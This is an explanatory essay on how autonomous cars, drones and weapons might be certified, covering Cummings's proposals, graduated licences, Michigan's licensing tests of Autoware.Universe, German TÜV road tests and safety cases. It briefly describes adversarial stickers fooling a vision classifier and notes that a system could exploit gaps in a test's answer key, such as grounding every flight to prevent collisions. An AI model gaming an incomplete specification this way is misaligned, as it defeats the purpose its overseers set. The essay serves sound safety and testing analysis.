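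A driver's eye chart measures only sharpness of sight, but a car with an excellent camera may record a cyclist clearly and still mislabel the image. The car's vision test must therefore measure recognition across many objects, distances, positions and weather conditions.

Cummings's favourite example is an altered stop sign. In 2017, researchers placed four small black and white stickers on one, and a vision algorithm classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would still see a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it. Such attacks work because training finds numerical patterns that separate one label from another, and these may differ from the patterns people use. An attacker can calculate which small change will produce a different label. Cummings told Martin that she regarded altering a sign this way as "passive" hacking, since the attacker changes the surroundings and never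 touches the car, and that she knew of no company addressing it. Another team later made an algorithm mislabel an object by changing a single pixel.

The experiment shows that an algorithm can score well on ordinary signs without recognising signs as people do. A driverless taxi might still stop at the junction, because it photographs the sign repeatedly as it approaches and may carry a map on which the sign is already marked. The map would not help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

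Cummings has since turned more to failures that need no attacker. In 2021 she still cited the stickers, but also said computer vision had contributed to several fatal Tesla crashes and to the death in Arizona. Cummings (2025), in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, a keynote that drew on California crash data, again listed perception among the problems of self-driving cars. In 2026 she told Physics Today that one driver-assistance system on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian dummy on a test track. These findings suggest that perception remains a weakness in at least some vehicles, but they don't show whether stickers would fool a current car.

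She would make the vision test strict at first and relax it as sensors improve, but has not said how strict. If a car detects a dummy in all of n independent approaches, a tester can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. After 200 approaches without a miss, that limit is 1.5%, which is far too high for a car that meets pedestrians all day. A car that missed one pedestrian in 100 would have about a 13% chance of passing all 200. Showing with the same confidence that a car misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss, and the result would hold only for the kind of pedestrian, speed and light tested.

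Software updates add to the cost, because a maker can send new software to every car overnight, whereas human eyesight changes slowly. Cummings asked whether each update should require a new test and admitted that no one, including her, had all the answers. A regulator could run most of the approaches in simulation, or repeat only the parts of the test that an update might affect, but would then have to trust the simulator or the maker's account of what had changed.

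Cummings was more specific about the overall standard, saying she would accept "a reliable 10% improvement over humans". Nobody could confirm that from road deaths before approving a car. In 2016 she cited a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show they are as safe as people. The figure comes from the same rule of three, dividing 3 by the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

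Proving that a car is only 10% safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the car will still be involved in some deaths. Suppose human drivers would cause N deaths over a given distance. The car should cause 0.1N fewer, but chance alone makes such a count vary by about √N. To pass a test at 95% confidence, the reduction must reach about 1.645√N, so N must be about 270. Human drivers cause that many deaths in roughly 25 billion miles, and even over that distance the car would have only an even chance of passing. Minor crashes are far more common, so counting them would give a result sooner, but the result would apply only to minor crashes. Proof before release must therefore come from tests, which are only as good as their predictive validity, or how well their results predict later performance on the road.

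### Meaningful human certification

Cummings applied her ideas about certification to weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in the magazine Technology and Society that cites her licensing chapter. She argues that "meaningful human control", which campaigners for a ban want required for all offensive weapons, has no settled meaning, and that people under time pressure often control weapons badly. In 1994, with humans in control throughout, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

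Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, which has two layers. In the first, senior people decide in advance whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions. In the second, testers establish whether the weapon is more likely than a person to identify and engage such a target successfully. The Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard for buildings and bridges that planners have mapped. For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings would require proof that the weapon is significantly better than people at identifying the target, responding to new events and respecting the rules of engagement. In her view, no weapon that relied on machine-learning vision could meet this requirement in 2019. She reproduces images in which an algorithm recognises a school bus when it is upright but not when it is on its side, as vehicles often are on a battlefield.

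Autonomous systems have to be compared with people "in similar circumstances". A missile should be compared with a pilot who may be tired and under fire, not with an analyst at a quiet desk. Similarly, a self-driving taxi that works only in a dry city should be compared with people driving the same streets in the same weather. A national average would include drunk drivers and icy country roads, and could make a mediocre system look good.

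Cummings places the burden of proof on the companies that make autonomous weapons and the armed forces that buy them. Both would have to certify the weapons to international standards, which nobody has yet written, and show that the weapons are strongly protected against hacking. She would also abolish the rule that shields American weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon proved better than people, she thinks commanders would be obliged to use it.

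Cummings's proposal does not cover mistakes by the people who choose a weapon's targets, as one of her own examples shows. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but intelligence staff had used faulty maps, and the review failed to catch the error. A test of the bomb's guidance would have found nothing wrong. Cummings acknowledges that people make such mistakes and says that the line of accountability is at least clear. Accountability helps afterwards, but preventing the strike would have required a better check on the people who chose the target.

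The second layer has a more immediate problem because, Cummings writes, engineers do not know how to predict when a vision algorithm will misidentify something, or how to test for all such errors. Until they do, no weapon of this kind can be certified to attack moving targets. Her certification would therefore at first forbid much of what the campaigners want to ban, but unlike a ban, it would allow such weapons later if they passed.

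Cummings thinks weapons, driverless cars and surgical robots all raise the same design question. The two layers apply fairly easily to civilian systems. For a robotaxi, people would decide in which districts, at what speeds and in what weather it may operate, and testers would then establish whether it can do the job under those conditions.

### From the machine to the system around it

By 2021 Cummings was writing more about how organisations misjudge their own technology. One of her examples was the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two crashes. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, and people assumed that new control software did not need to be treated as a new component. She judged that the software was immature even though the airframe was mature. She called on companies and regulators to agree on criteria and certification protocols before makers release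 such products to the public.

Cummings's later talks place the machine within a larger system. *Deploying AI* lists among the lessons of self-driving cars that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation, and that maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it. Such maintenance resembles the recurrent checks that keep a pilot's certificate valid. In the 2025 keynote, Cummings grouped the implications for design and testing under human behaviour, AI blind spots and the environment. *Are We There Yet?*, a talk on assessing the hazards of self-driving, presents an "Embedded AI Swiss Cheese Model", named after the psychologist James Reason's picture of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. An examination of the car would be one such layer.

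In the same talk, Cummings also says that "vision-only self-driving is a non-starter", referring to cars that rely on cameras without laser or radar sensors. This fits poorly with her 2018 argument, because an authority that certifies only performance has no reason to reject a set of sensors in advance and could simply let the car fail the test. Her judgement makes more sense if tests cannot cover everything, because examiners would then also need to look at the design.

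Remote operators have become more important in her work. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, the host noted that she had publicly warned against allowing remotely controlled vehicles on public roads. In September 2026, she told Physics Today that there are no truly self-driving cars, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. She said that during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, Waymo's taxis stopped and gridlocked the city while waiting for a response from their operators. Examining a single taxi would probably not have revealed this problem, because it depended on how many taxis needed help at once and how many people were available to help. In her research on dispatch centres, she accordingly studies how to divide tasks so that operators have neither too much nor too little to do.

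In the same interview, Cummings strongly objects to giving large language models control of weapons or a role in nuclear reactors. She argues that neural networks are unpredictable by design, since a user who repeats a question gets a different answer. This claim is too broad. Developers can largely remove the randomness from a language model's choice of words, and a vision network that is no longer being trained normally has none. A slight change in the scene can still alter the vision network's output. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings gives the example of a car that brakes suddenly for a shadow.

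In the 2026 interview, Cummings discusses human-centred design, workload and attention, but does not mention licences or vision tests. She does not withdraw the licensing proposal, but she now puts more weight on the people who work with the machine, whom an examination of the machine alone would leave out.

### What depends on the technology of 2018

Some of Cummings's case relied on limits of machines that engineers have since improved. In 2017 she cited algorithms that named objects correctly 15.8% of the time among 22,000 categories, and 60 to 70% of the time among 1,000. The best classifiers now exceed 90% on a standard test with 1,000 categories. Her claim that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning is also weaker now, because models trained on both text and images can often infer that a half-hidden red octagon is a stop sign and explain why. That doesn't show whether a car could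 rely on such a model in the second before it must brake, and Cummings now emphasises reliability.

Cummings's forecast for driverless cars has held up less well. In 2018 she thought it would be another 15 to 20 years before someone could call a car by phone, get in the back and ride to Las Vegas. Within eight years, people in San Francisco could summon a driverless taxi, although it operated only in a limited area and had remote help.

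Cummings's case also relied on there being no earlier generation of driverless vehicles. In Duke Today's *The 'Car Wrecks' Ahead in the World of Artificial Intelligence and Transportation* (2019), she criticised fast-track approval by equivalence, in which a regulator accepts a product because it resembles one already in use. Autonomous vehicles, she said, "really have no equivalent". A regulator could now compare a new robotaxi with an older one, but her account of the 737 MAX is a reason for caution, since two vehicles can look alike and run very different software.

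Performance tests will be needed for as long as engineers cannot predict a learned component's behaviour by inspecting it, even if cars see better than they did in 2018. Cummings's objection to demonstrations holds for any technology, since a company that chooses the road and the weather can make a weak system look strong.

Cummings's doubts about human supervisors concern human limits, which have not changed. In 2018 she said that Level 3 cars, which rely on a human to take over when needed, should not exist. Her team has since measured brain activity in people driving a simulator for four hours and found that it fell on average after about 20 minutes. A person who only watches the car drive is unlikely to stay more alert than these drivers did.

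Where the burden of proof should fall depends on values as much as evidence. Some supporters of driverless cars accept that the cars will kill people, because they expect total deaths to fall. On that view, a long wait for proof could itself cause deaths. In a 2014 article attached to her Senate testimony, Cummings and Jason Ryan, then a doctoral student at MIT, replied that nobody had yet shown that deaths would fall, and that many people morally object to shifting responsibility from humans to computers. Better safety data could show whether deaths would fall, but people with that moral objection could still oppose a car that drives better than any human.

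## Driving tests and graduated licences for machines

Cummings argued that authorities should examine machines but did not design an examination. Other groups have drawn up procedures, and a few have tried them on working software. These groups borrow the road test from human driver licensing, along with the practice of giving beginners limited permission that widens later.

In 2015, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan called for a licensing test for self-driving vehicles. According to the university's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, they expected self-driving cars to vary in ability, as people do, because sensors, maps and software differ from maker to maker.

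*Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* answered "no … and yes" on graduated licences. A teenager who practises in good weather also becomes somewhat better at driving in bad weather, whereas an autonomous car will improve in snow only when its maker sends new software. Fortune (2015) noted that machine learning could change this. California lifts a new driver's night-time restriction after a year, assuming that the driver has learned something by then, but an autonomous car could still be as bad at night as on its first day. Restrictions can still be useful for a machine, but an authority would need evidence before lifting them.

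### Permission that grows with the evidence

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) sets out a scheme of this kind for military machines. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, produced it for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The licence would cover only certain missions in stated surroundings, just as an ordinary driver's licence does not cover buses. It would mean that there is enough assurance for the purpose, without claiming to prove that the holder is safe beyond all doubt.

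Tate and colleagues propose a licence because nobody can test an autonomous system exhaustively. Suppose a drone's situation depends on 20 factors, such as wind, light and the distance to the nearest tree, and each factor has only five possible values. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator running a million tests a second would take about three years to run them all, and a real flight is a long sequence of such situations. The surroundings may also contain something no tester thought of, and several machines working together may behave in ways that none does alone. Even a complete set of tests would go out of date for a system that keeps learning, so they conclude that testing such a system may never end.

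The authority can license a system for the conditions in which testers already have strong evidence of its safety. Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate. These errors matter most near trees, buildings and power lines. The authority might first license the drone for light winds over flat ground. Later licences could allow either stronger winds over flat ground or light winds among obstacles. The drone could fly in stronger winds among obstacles only after the authority granted general permission, which would be the last step.

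A machine with a good record in each of two hazardous conditions still needs separate evidence that it can handle both at once, because each danger makes the other worse. A drone that drifts three metres off course over an open field harms nobody, but the same drift among trees could bring it down.

The drone can be given more control in the same way. A person might at first steer it remotely, then only approve its plans, and finally let it fly alone. Successful flights in the easier modes would count towards a licence for the harder ones, along with test results, mathematical proofs about the software, and perhaps the developer's record with earlier systems. This partly answers Sivak and Schoettle's doubt about graduated licences, because the authority can learn from the machine's experience even when the machine does not, though only about conditions like those the machine has already met.

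All this evidence depends on being able to tell good behaviour from bad. In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever determines whether a program has passed a test. Tate and colleagues want a "normative oracle", whose three parts they compare to an answer key, a grader and a score. For the drone, the answer key might require it to photograph the target and stay at least ten metres from any obstacle. The grader would compare the flight log with those requirements, and the score would record how closely the drone met them. Engineers would write many oracles, for the whole system and for its parts, and run them automatically where they could, while human experts judged the rest.

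An oracle doesn't have to specify the best action beforehand. It is hard to choose a good path across rough ground, but easy to see afterwards that a vehicle has got stuck. This makes it easier to mark tests at the highest level of Cummings's scheme, where no rule gives the answer but the outcome often shows whether the choice was sensible. However, a drone that flew between two power lines and survived would score well unless the oracle also required a safe distance. Tate and colleagues therefore want testers to examine small departures from the standard even when the machine has passed.

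Developers may want to build a good oracle into the machine so that it can monitor and correct itself, but Tate and colleagues warn that the developers will then need a new oracle to check the result. On the Boeing 787, a check for misaligned packets of transponder data became part of the routine for handling them. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it in testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

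The answer key, or test oracle, is the hardest part to write. Tate and colleagues concede that current practice seldom produces requirements complete and clear enough to derive one. If the key omits something, the machine can exploit the omission. For example, an air traffic control system could prevent collisions by grounding every flight. When a customer changes the requirements, engineers must alter the system and then rebuild the case for every licence that depended on the old design. Tate and colleagues also recommend periodic recertification for systems that learn. They present their proposal as a framework and admit that they cannot say in advance how to carry out every step.

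### Michigan's fourteen situations

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan has run a licensing test on real driving software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests. In the Driver Licensing Test, the software must handle set situations, and in the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives whole trips through simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this structure but renames the licensing test the Behavioral Competency Test. Neither test requires the examiner to know how the software works.

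The licensing test covers 14 situations, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and meeting a pedestrian. The types of crash these situations represent made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. The testers generate dozens of cases for each situation. When another car cuts in, for example, each case is defined by the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to change lanes.

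To avoid hitting a slower car ahead, a car that brakes steadily from the start must decelerate at roughly the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap. If the other car is 10 metres ahead and 5 metres per second slower, the required deceleration is 5² ÷ (2 × 10) = 1.25 m/s², which is gentle. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower at the same distance, the required deceleration is 5 m/s², which would throw passengers against their seat belts.

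The group compared such figures with 11,701 cut-ins recorded in real traffic. A case counts as high-risk if it demands harder braking than people used in 99% of those events. The testers leave out cases that need almost no reaction and those in which nobody could avoid a collision, and they sample most densely from the high-risk cases.

Each case is run three times, and one collision in any run fails the case. One failed case fails the situation, and one failed situation fails the whole test. This is far stricter than a teenager's road test, which allows minor mistakes and doesn't include emergencies.

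The group tested Autoware.Universe, free self-driving software, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The simulated drives took place in daylight and dry weather at up to 30 mph. The software failed both rounds of testing. Liu and colleagues reported the first round in 2025, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the second. The table gives failed cases for the first round and the share of runs with a collision for the second.

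| Situation | May 2025: cases failed | October 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Follow the car ahead | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifts over, same direction | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts over | 51 of 51 | 71% |
| Go straight while another car turns left | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Turn left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| Go straight while another car turns right | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
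| Turn right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Join a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 55 of 74 | 46% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 0 of 40 | 0% |

The software passed six situations in each test, but only four were the same. It went from failing to passing on cut-ins and on cars drifting over from the next lane, and from passing to failing on left turns and on joining a roundabout. The testers had changed some sets of cases between the tests, using 91 left turns instead of 53, and the software may have changed too. The choice of cases matters a great deal when one collision means failure. An authority that licensed each skill separately would have allowed left turns after the first test and forbidden them after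 the second.

Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that a car which passes the test can handle the situation as a whole. To get there, they also assume that a car that copes with one gap and speed will very probably cope with similar, untested ones. A harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. This is reasonable if a failure comes from braking too late or too weakly, since the outcome then changes smoothly with distance and speed, but less so for learned components, in which a few stickers can cause errors.

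The testers bypassed the software's perception and gave it the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian, so the failures in the table are failures of judgement or control. In one low-risk case from the first round, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead. The software did not brake until the car was very close, then braked at no more than 2.5 m/s², and the car hit the pedestrian. A car that had to detect the pedestrian with its own cameras could have done worse, so Cummings's vision test would be needed as well as this one.

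In the second round, the group also graded caution. In 93% of runs, the software waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left the crossing before moving. It also overreacted to 81% of cut-ins. Liu and colleagues regard such timidity as a fault, because a car that brakes harder than other drivers expect may cause a rear-end crash. Grades like these could identify a car that avoids collisions by hardly moving, but they don't currently affect the result, so a very timid car could still pass.

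### Making rare dangers common

The Driving Intelligence Test is meant to find failures that nobody has thought to write a test case for. The software drives laps of the simulated town among vehicles that behave like human drivers. Dangerous events are so rare in ordinary traffic that the software might drive for a very long time without meeting one. The group therefore makes them more common and corrects the result to account for this, a statistical method called importance sampling.

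Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and that the car under test crashes in one of every five such cut-ins. Its true crash rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and ordinary simulated traffic would need a million encounters to produce 20 crashes. If the testers make the cut-in happen once in ten encounters, they can expect 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes in only 1,000 encounters. Because they made the cut-in 1,000 times more common, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is

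(20 × 1/1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

the same answer from a thousandth of the driving.

At each moment, the simulator identifies the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger by multiplying the chance that a human driver would make a certain move by the chance that the move would cause a crash. It then makes that vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. To estimate the chance of a crash, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This is a weakness, because the method concentrates on situations people find hard. A failure in a situation people find easy stays as rare in the simulator as on the road, and a few thousand laps might miss it.

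To produce mistakes, the program occasionally makes a simulated driver briefly overlook a nearby vehicle. The group tuned these lapses until the mix of crashes resembled Michigan's. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records. This close match is partly due to the tuning, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

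Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 simulated laps, which took 936 hours of computing. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the software would still crash 100 times as often as people. Judging a good robotaxi would require a much more accurate simulator. If the simulator's estimates could be wrong by 20%, it could not confirm the 10% improvement over humans that Cummings said she would accept.

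The laps also exposed faults that the 14 situations had not. At a small roundabout, an entering car sometimes made the software replan its path and then get stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the group reported it. The fault did not cause a crash, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones. At another point, the software stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street because it did not account for the other driver's red light. It also crashed repeatedly because it took its right of way when other drivers were plainly not going to stop.

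Liu and colleagues then tried the licensing test on a physical track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a system whose driver must be ready to take over. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into the Tesla's path. At 20 mph, the Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each of two situations that Autoware.Universe had failed in simulation. These were too few cases to rank it against the other software, and the group intended the runs only to show that testers can examine a commercial car without the maker's help.

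### Tasks reserved for naval pilots

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, applies similar thinking to military flying. In the US Navy, engineers clear an aircraft for flight on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. According to the thesis, the commanding officer who signs a pilot's qualification relies largely on trust in the pilot's decisions when something abnormal happens, and no method existed for placing that trust in a machine.

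The thesis replaces some of that trust with requirements. It breaks a pilot's task into basic steps and uses them to derive a specification of the limits within which the aircraft may act by itself. A protocol based on mathematical analysis of the specification then helps software developers keep the aircraft within those limits. This is closer to product certification than to an examination, although the requirements come from the pilot's job.

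Flight-test data from an autonomous system showed how far ordinary testing could support the case for certification. The system completed one of the pilot's tasks under controlled conditions, but could not complete it in unanticipated conditions where a pilot would use judgement. The data cover only one system and one task, but the failure occurred where the commanding officer's trust would have mattered most.

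The thesis also examines when a machine should stop relying on its own perception of its surroundings. As an aircraft's sensors degrade, the information they provide eventually becomes too poor for sound decisions about flying. The thesis uses simulation to develop an objective measure of when this happens for one task. An examiner could use such a measure to check whether an aircraft gives up a task in time, which a test under good conditions would not reveal.

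### Official road tests

Authorities have been giving road tests to driverless cars since May 2012, when Nevada officials rode in a Google Prius in Las Vegas and licensed it for trials on public roads. Google had chosen the route and limited the weather conditions, and its engineers took control twice during the drive. Singapore later required developers to pass an assessment on a closed circuit before trying their vehicles on public roads. Beijing introduced graded test permits, with harder track tests for the higher grades. Passing these tests allowed a developer to continue testing, usually with a person on board, but did not qualify a vehicle to carry the public unsupervised.

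Germany includes a road test in its approval of driverless vehicles. A vehicle first needs type approval, and an authority must then approve the area where it will operate. For this second step, independent experts watch how the vehicle handles real traffic there. Dirk Stenkamp, president of the association of TÜV inspection bodies, says the second step is necessary because traffic lights and signs work differently from city to city (All About Industries, 2026). The permission can be widened in stages, like the drone's licence, but here each extension adds an area.

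TÜV inspectors tried a new method for this test in Berlin on Edgar, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Edgar drove the same route through the city three times. Three teams of inspectors rode along and independently judged its driving, based on tasks in official German assessment guidelines. Using several teams is sensible because it can show whether the result depends on who is marking, which would make the test unreliable.

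The TÜV association reported in June 2026 that Edgar had driven safely and reliably and that the method was practical. This is good evidence that inspectors can run such a test, but three drives are too few to show much about the car. A car that made a serious mistake on one drive in five would complete three clean drives about half the time. TÜV bodies would carry out such tests if they became compulsory, so they have an interest in the method's success.

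Edgar still does not qualify for regular service. German approval requires a technical supervision system through which someone can monitor the vehicle and intervene, and Edgar lacks one. The TÜV association also wants inspectors to have access to the vehicle's safety data, and wants a digital record kept of every software version and inspection throughout its life.

The organisers of the Munich motor show IAA MOBILITY planned a "Driver's License Exam" for September 2025 with TUM and the inspection company DEKRA, according to the show's *Experience as a Key Element*. Companies and research teams could enter systems ranging from driver assistance to full self-driving within set limits. According to TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving*, successful entrants would receive a symbolic licence at a publicity ceremony.

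The terms of entry made it a weak test. DEKRA would check the systems beforehand to ensure "safe and successful demonstration runs", and entrants would receive a detailed data set of the route (TUM, 2025). When the candidate knows the road and the examiner has already removed likely failures, the test is a demonstration of the kind that Cummings criticised in 2016. Knowing the route isn't cheating, though, because robotaxi companies also map their streets in advance.

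### Public trust and the missing sixteen years

Even if a driving test is only a ceremony, it may still influence the public. Pfotenhauer and colleagues, among them Markus Lienkamp, whose institute at TUM provided the route data, suggested in Science Robotics that driving exams may do more for trust than technical checklists. This is plausible because most adults have taken a driving test or know someone who has, while very few could assess a maker's safety documents. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving vehicle. Liu also expects a test to help developers. He told reporters that companies whose vehicles had passed would "face less resistance from the cities" (Fortune, 2024).

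Philip Koopman objects to relying on a driving test for machines because people who trust a human driver with a licence also assume that the driver has some maturity. A 16-year-old American qualifies for a licence by passing the test and being old enough. The test shows that the teenager can handle a car and knows the rules, and the age requirement stands in for some maturity. By maturity, Koopman means noticing that something is wrong, staying out of danger, and not driving when unfit. He also means stopping safely after a fault, improvising when something strange happens, and allowing for other drivers' mistakes. The road test was not designed to measure these abilities and measures little of them.

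Koopman accepts that age is an imperfect guide to maturity, and that machines may manage some or even most of these things. But he thinks they are especially poor at noticing when they don't understand what is happening. If he is right, the familiarity of a licence could mislead passengers. They would assume that a robotaxi that passed its test, like a teenager who passed, also has common sense, which nobody tested.

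The advocates' best reply is that examiners can test parts of maturity directly, so a machine's driving test doesn't have to copy a teenager's. Michigan's simulated traffic already checks whether a car allows for other drivers' mistakes, and it showed Autoware.Universe taking its right of way instead of allowing for them. With a measure like the one in the naval thesis, examiners could degrade a car's sensors step by step and see whether it stops in time. They could also disable a part on a test track, or order a taxi to drive into a snowstorm that its licence excludes.

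The ability to improvise is harder to test, because nobody can stage every surprise. Graduated permission limits the harm while the authority learns how the machine handles surprises. It does not test the ability itself, and a machine that has encountered no surprises in a quiet district has given little evidence of how it would handle one.

Advocates can also defend a test that measures only basic skills. Liu acknowledges that no test could prevent every crash, but says a company ready to deploy its cars widely should find a basic competency test "small cake". Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it. Software that hits most pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing should not be on the road, whatever its other merits, and Michigan's test revealed this fault without harming anyone.

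Liu and colleagues add that more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes in one study happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare events alone. The figure supports testing ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that rare events are unimportant. If 95% of miles were driven in ordinary conditions and 90% of crashes happened there, unusual conditions would be about twice as dangerous per mile.

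A basic test is therefore most useful for screening out bad systems. It would be less useful for comparing the leading robotaxis, because all of them might pass, and their remaining faults would probably lie in the situations that Koopman worries about. An authority could reasonably require the test for screening, provided it did not call the result a driver's licence. Liu's group dropped that name in 2026, although it is much of what makes the test familiar to the public.

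## Certifying the design with evidence and a safety case

A driving test shows what a machine does on one occasion, but its maker can also find out why. Cummings argued for performance tests by pointing out that nobody certifies drivers' brains cell by cell. That would be impossible, but engineers can open a delivery robot, trace its wiring, cut a sensor cable to see how it responds, and read a log of its decisions. Even if they can't interpret a learned component, they can inspect its training data and the sensors, brakes and back-up systems around it. People who regard an autonomous system as a product think a certifying authority should use all this information.

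Inspecting the design also allows engineers to support claims that testing alone could not. Suppose a robot may miss at most one pedestrian in 100 million encounters. By the rule of three, testers who knew nothing about its design would need 300 million encounters without a miss. Now suppose the robot has two detectors and stops if either one responds. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in

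10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million encounters.

Testing each detector to that level takes only about 30,000 encounters. The engineers must still show that the misses are independent, since thick fog could cause both detectors to miss at once. But they can search the design for shared weaknesses like this one, which a road test would reveal only in fog.

The older product rules give engineers little help in combining such varied evidence about a machine that interprets its surroundings. The new UN driving rules require a safety case, a structured argument meant to bring this evidence together.

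### A safety case for a delivery robot

Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The writer of a safety case makes a claim, explains which smaller claims would establish it, and provides evidence for each. Someone else then challenges the case. The invented example below concerns a robot that carries groceries along city pavements and must yield to pedestrians.

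The maker claims that the robot yields to pedestrians on the dry pavements of one district, by day, at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. A reviewer must be able to check every part of the claim, so the maker defines yielding as stopping at least half a metre short of anyone whose path crosses the robot's.

The argument is that the robot will yield if it detects the person early enough, decides to stop, and stops in the distance available, and if it also stops safely when a part fails. A calculation links detection to braking. If the robot reacts in 0.4 seconds and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², it travels

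(1.5 × 0.4) + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 metres

before stopping. This takes 1.4 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking towards the robot at the same speed covers 2.1 metres. With the half-metre margin, the total is 3.95 metres, so the maker requires the robot to detect people at least four metres away.

The maker then collects evidence, and a reviewer challenges it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Challenge |
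|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people at four metres | 30,000 approaches by people on a test site, with no misses | Did they include a crouching child, or someone carrying a mattress? |
| It decides to stop | A proof that the software orders a stop whenever a detector reports a person in the path | What if the detectors lose sight of the person for half a second? |
| It stops within 1.35 metres | 500 measured stops with a full load | Were any of them downhill? |
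| It stops safely after a fault | Tests in which engineers disconnect each sensor and motor in turn | Could one loose plug disable both detectors? |

On a downward slope of one in ten, gravity reduces the robot's braking from 1.5 to about 0.5 m/s². The robot then needs about 2.8 metres and more than three seconds to stop. A pedestrian can walk nearly five metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect people more than eight metres away. The 30,000 approaches at four metres therefore no longer support the claim. The maker could fit better brakes, lower the speed limit on slopes, or exclude steep streets from the operational design domain.

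A challenge can also show that the main claim is wrong. In Pittsburgh in October 2019, a delivery robot waiting at a kerb ramp blocked Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, as she was crossing the road. The robot was standing still and touched nobody, so it would have met the invented maker's definition of yielding. More brake tests would not have exposed the problem. The maker would have to add to its claim that the robot never waits on a ramp and always leaves room for a wheelchair, and provide evidence for both.

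### UL 4600

The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020. Philip Koopman, who objects to relying on driving tests for machines, led the drafting. The standard covers products that work without human supervision, and it sets no minimum test mileage, pass mark or list of required sensors. The maker chooses how to argue that its product is safe, but must address a long list of topics, including machine learning, interaction with people, maintenance and the software tools used in development. Some topics are mandatory, while for others the maker may explain why they don't apply.

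The lists also include common mistakes, so a small company can learn from accidents and near misses elsewhere. This helps companies find some of the requirements that nobody states, but not all of them, because someone has to encounter a problem like the kerb ramp before adding it to a list.

UL 4600 also requires an assessor to check whether the argument and evidence support the claim, but it does not set how much risk the public should accept. The assessor may work for the same company but must be independent of the team that wrote the case. The maker must choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the product is in service. For the robot, these might include how often it brakes for someone it first detected less than four metres away.

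### What engineers can prove

A mathematical proof can cover situations that no tester tries. To decide where proofs can help, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer contains fast control loops, such as an autopilot's or the one that keeps the delivery robot on course. The rules layer applies explicit rules to a symbolic description of the surroundings, such as "person ahead, three metres". The principles layer takes over when no rule fits or following the rules would do harm. If an ambulance crew needs the whole pavement, for example, the robot may have to roll into the road, which its rules normally forbid. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial system that worked at the rules layer, and their only example of the principles layer in flying was human pilots.

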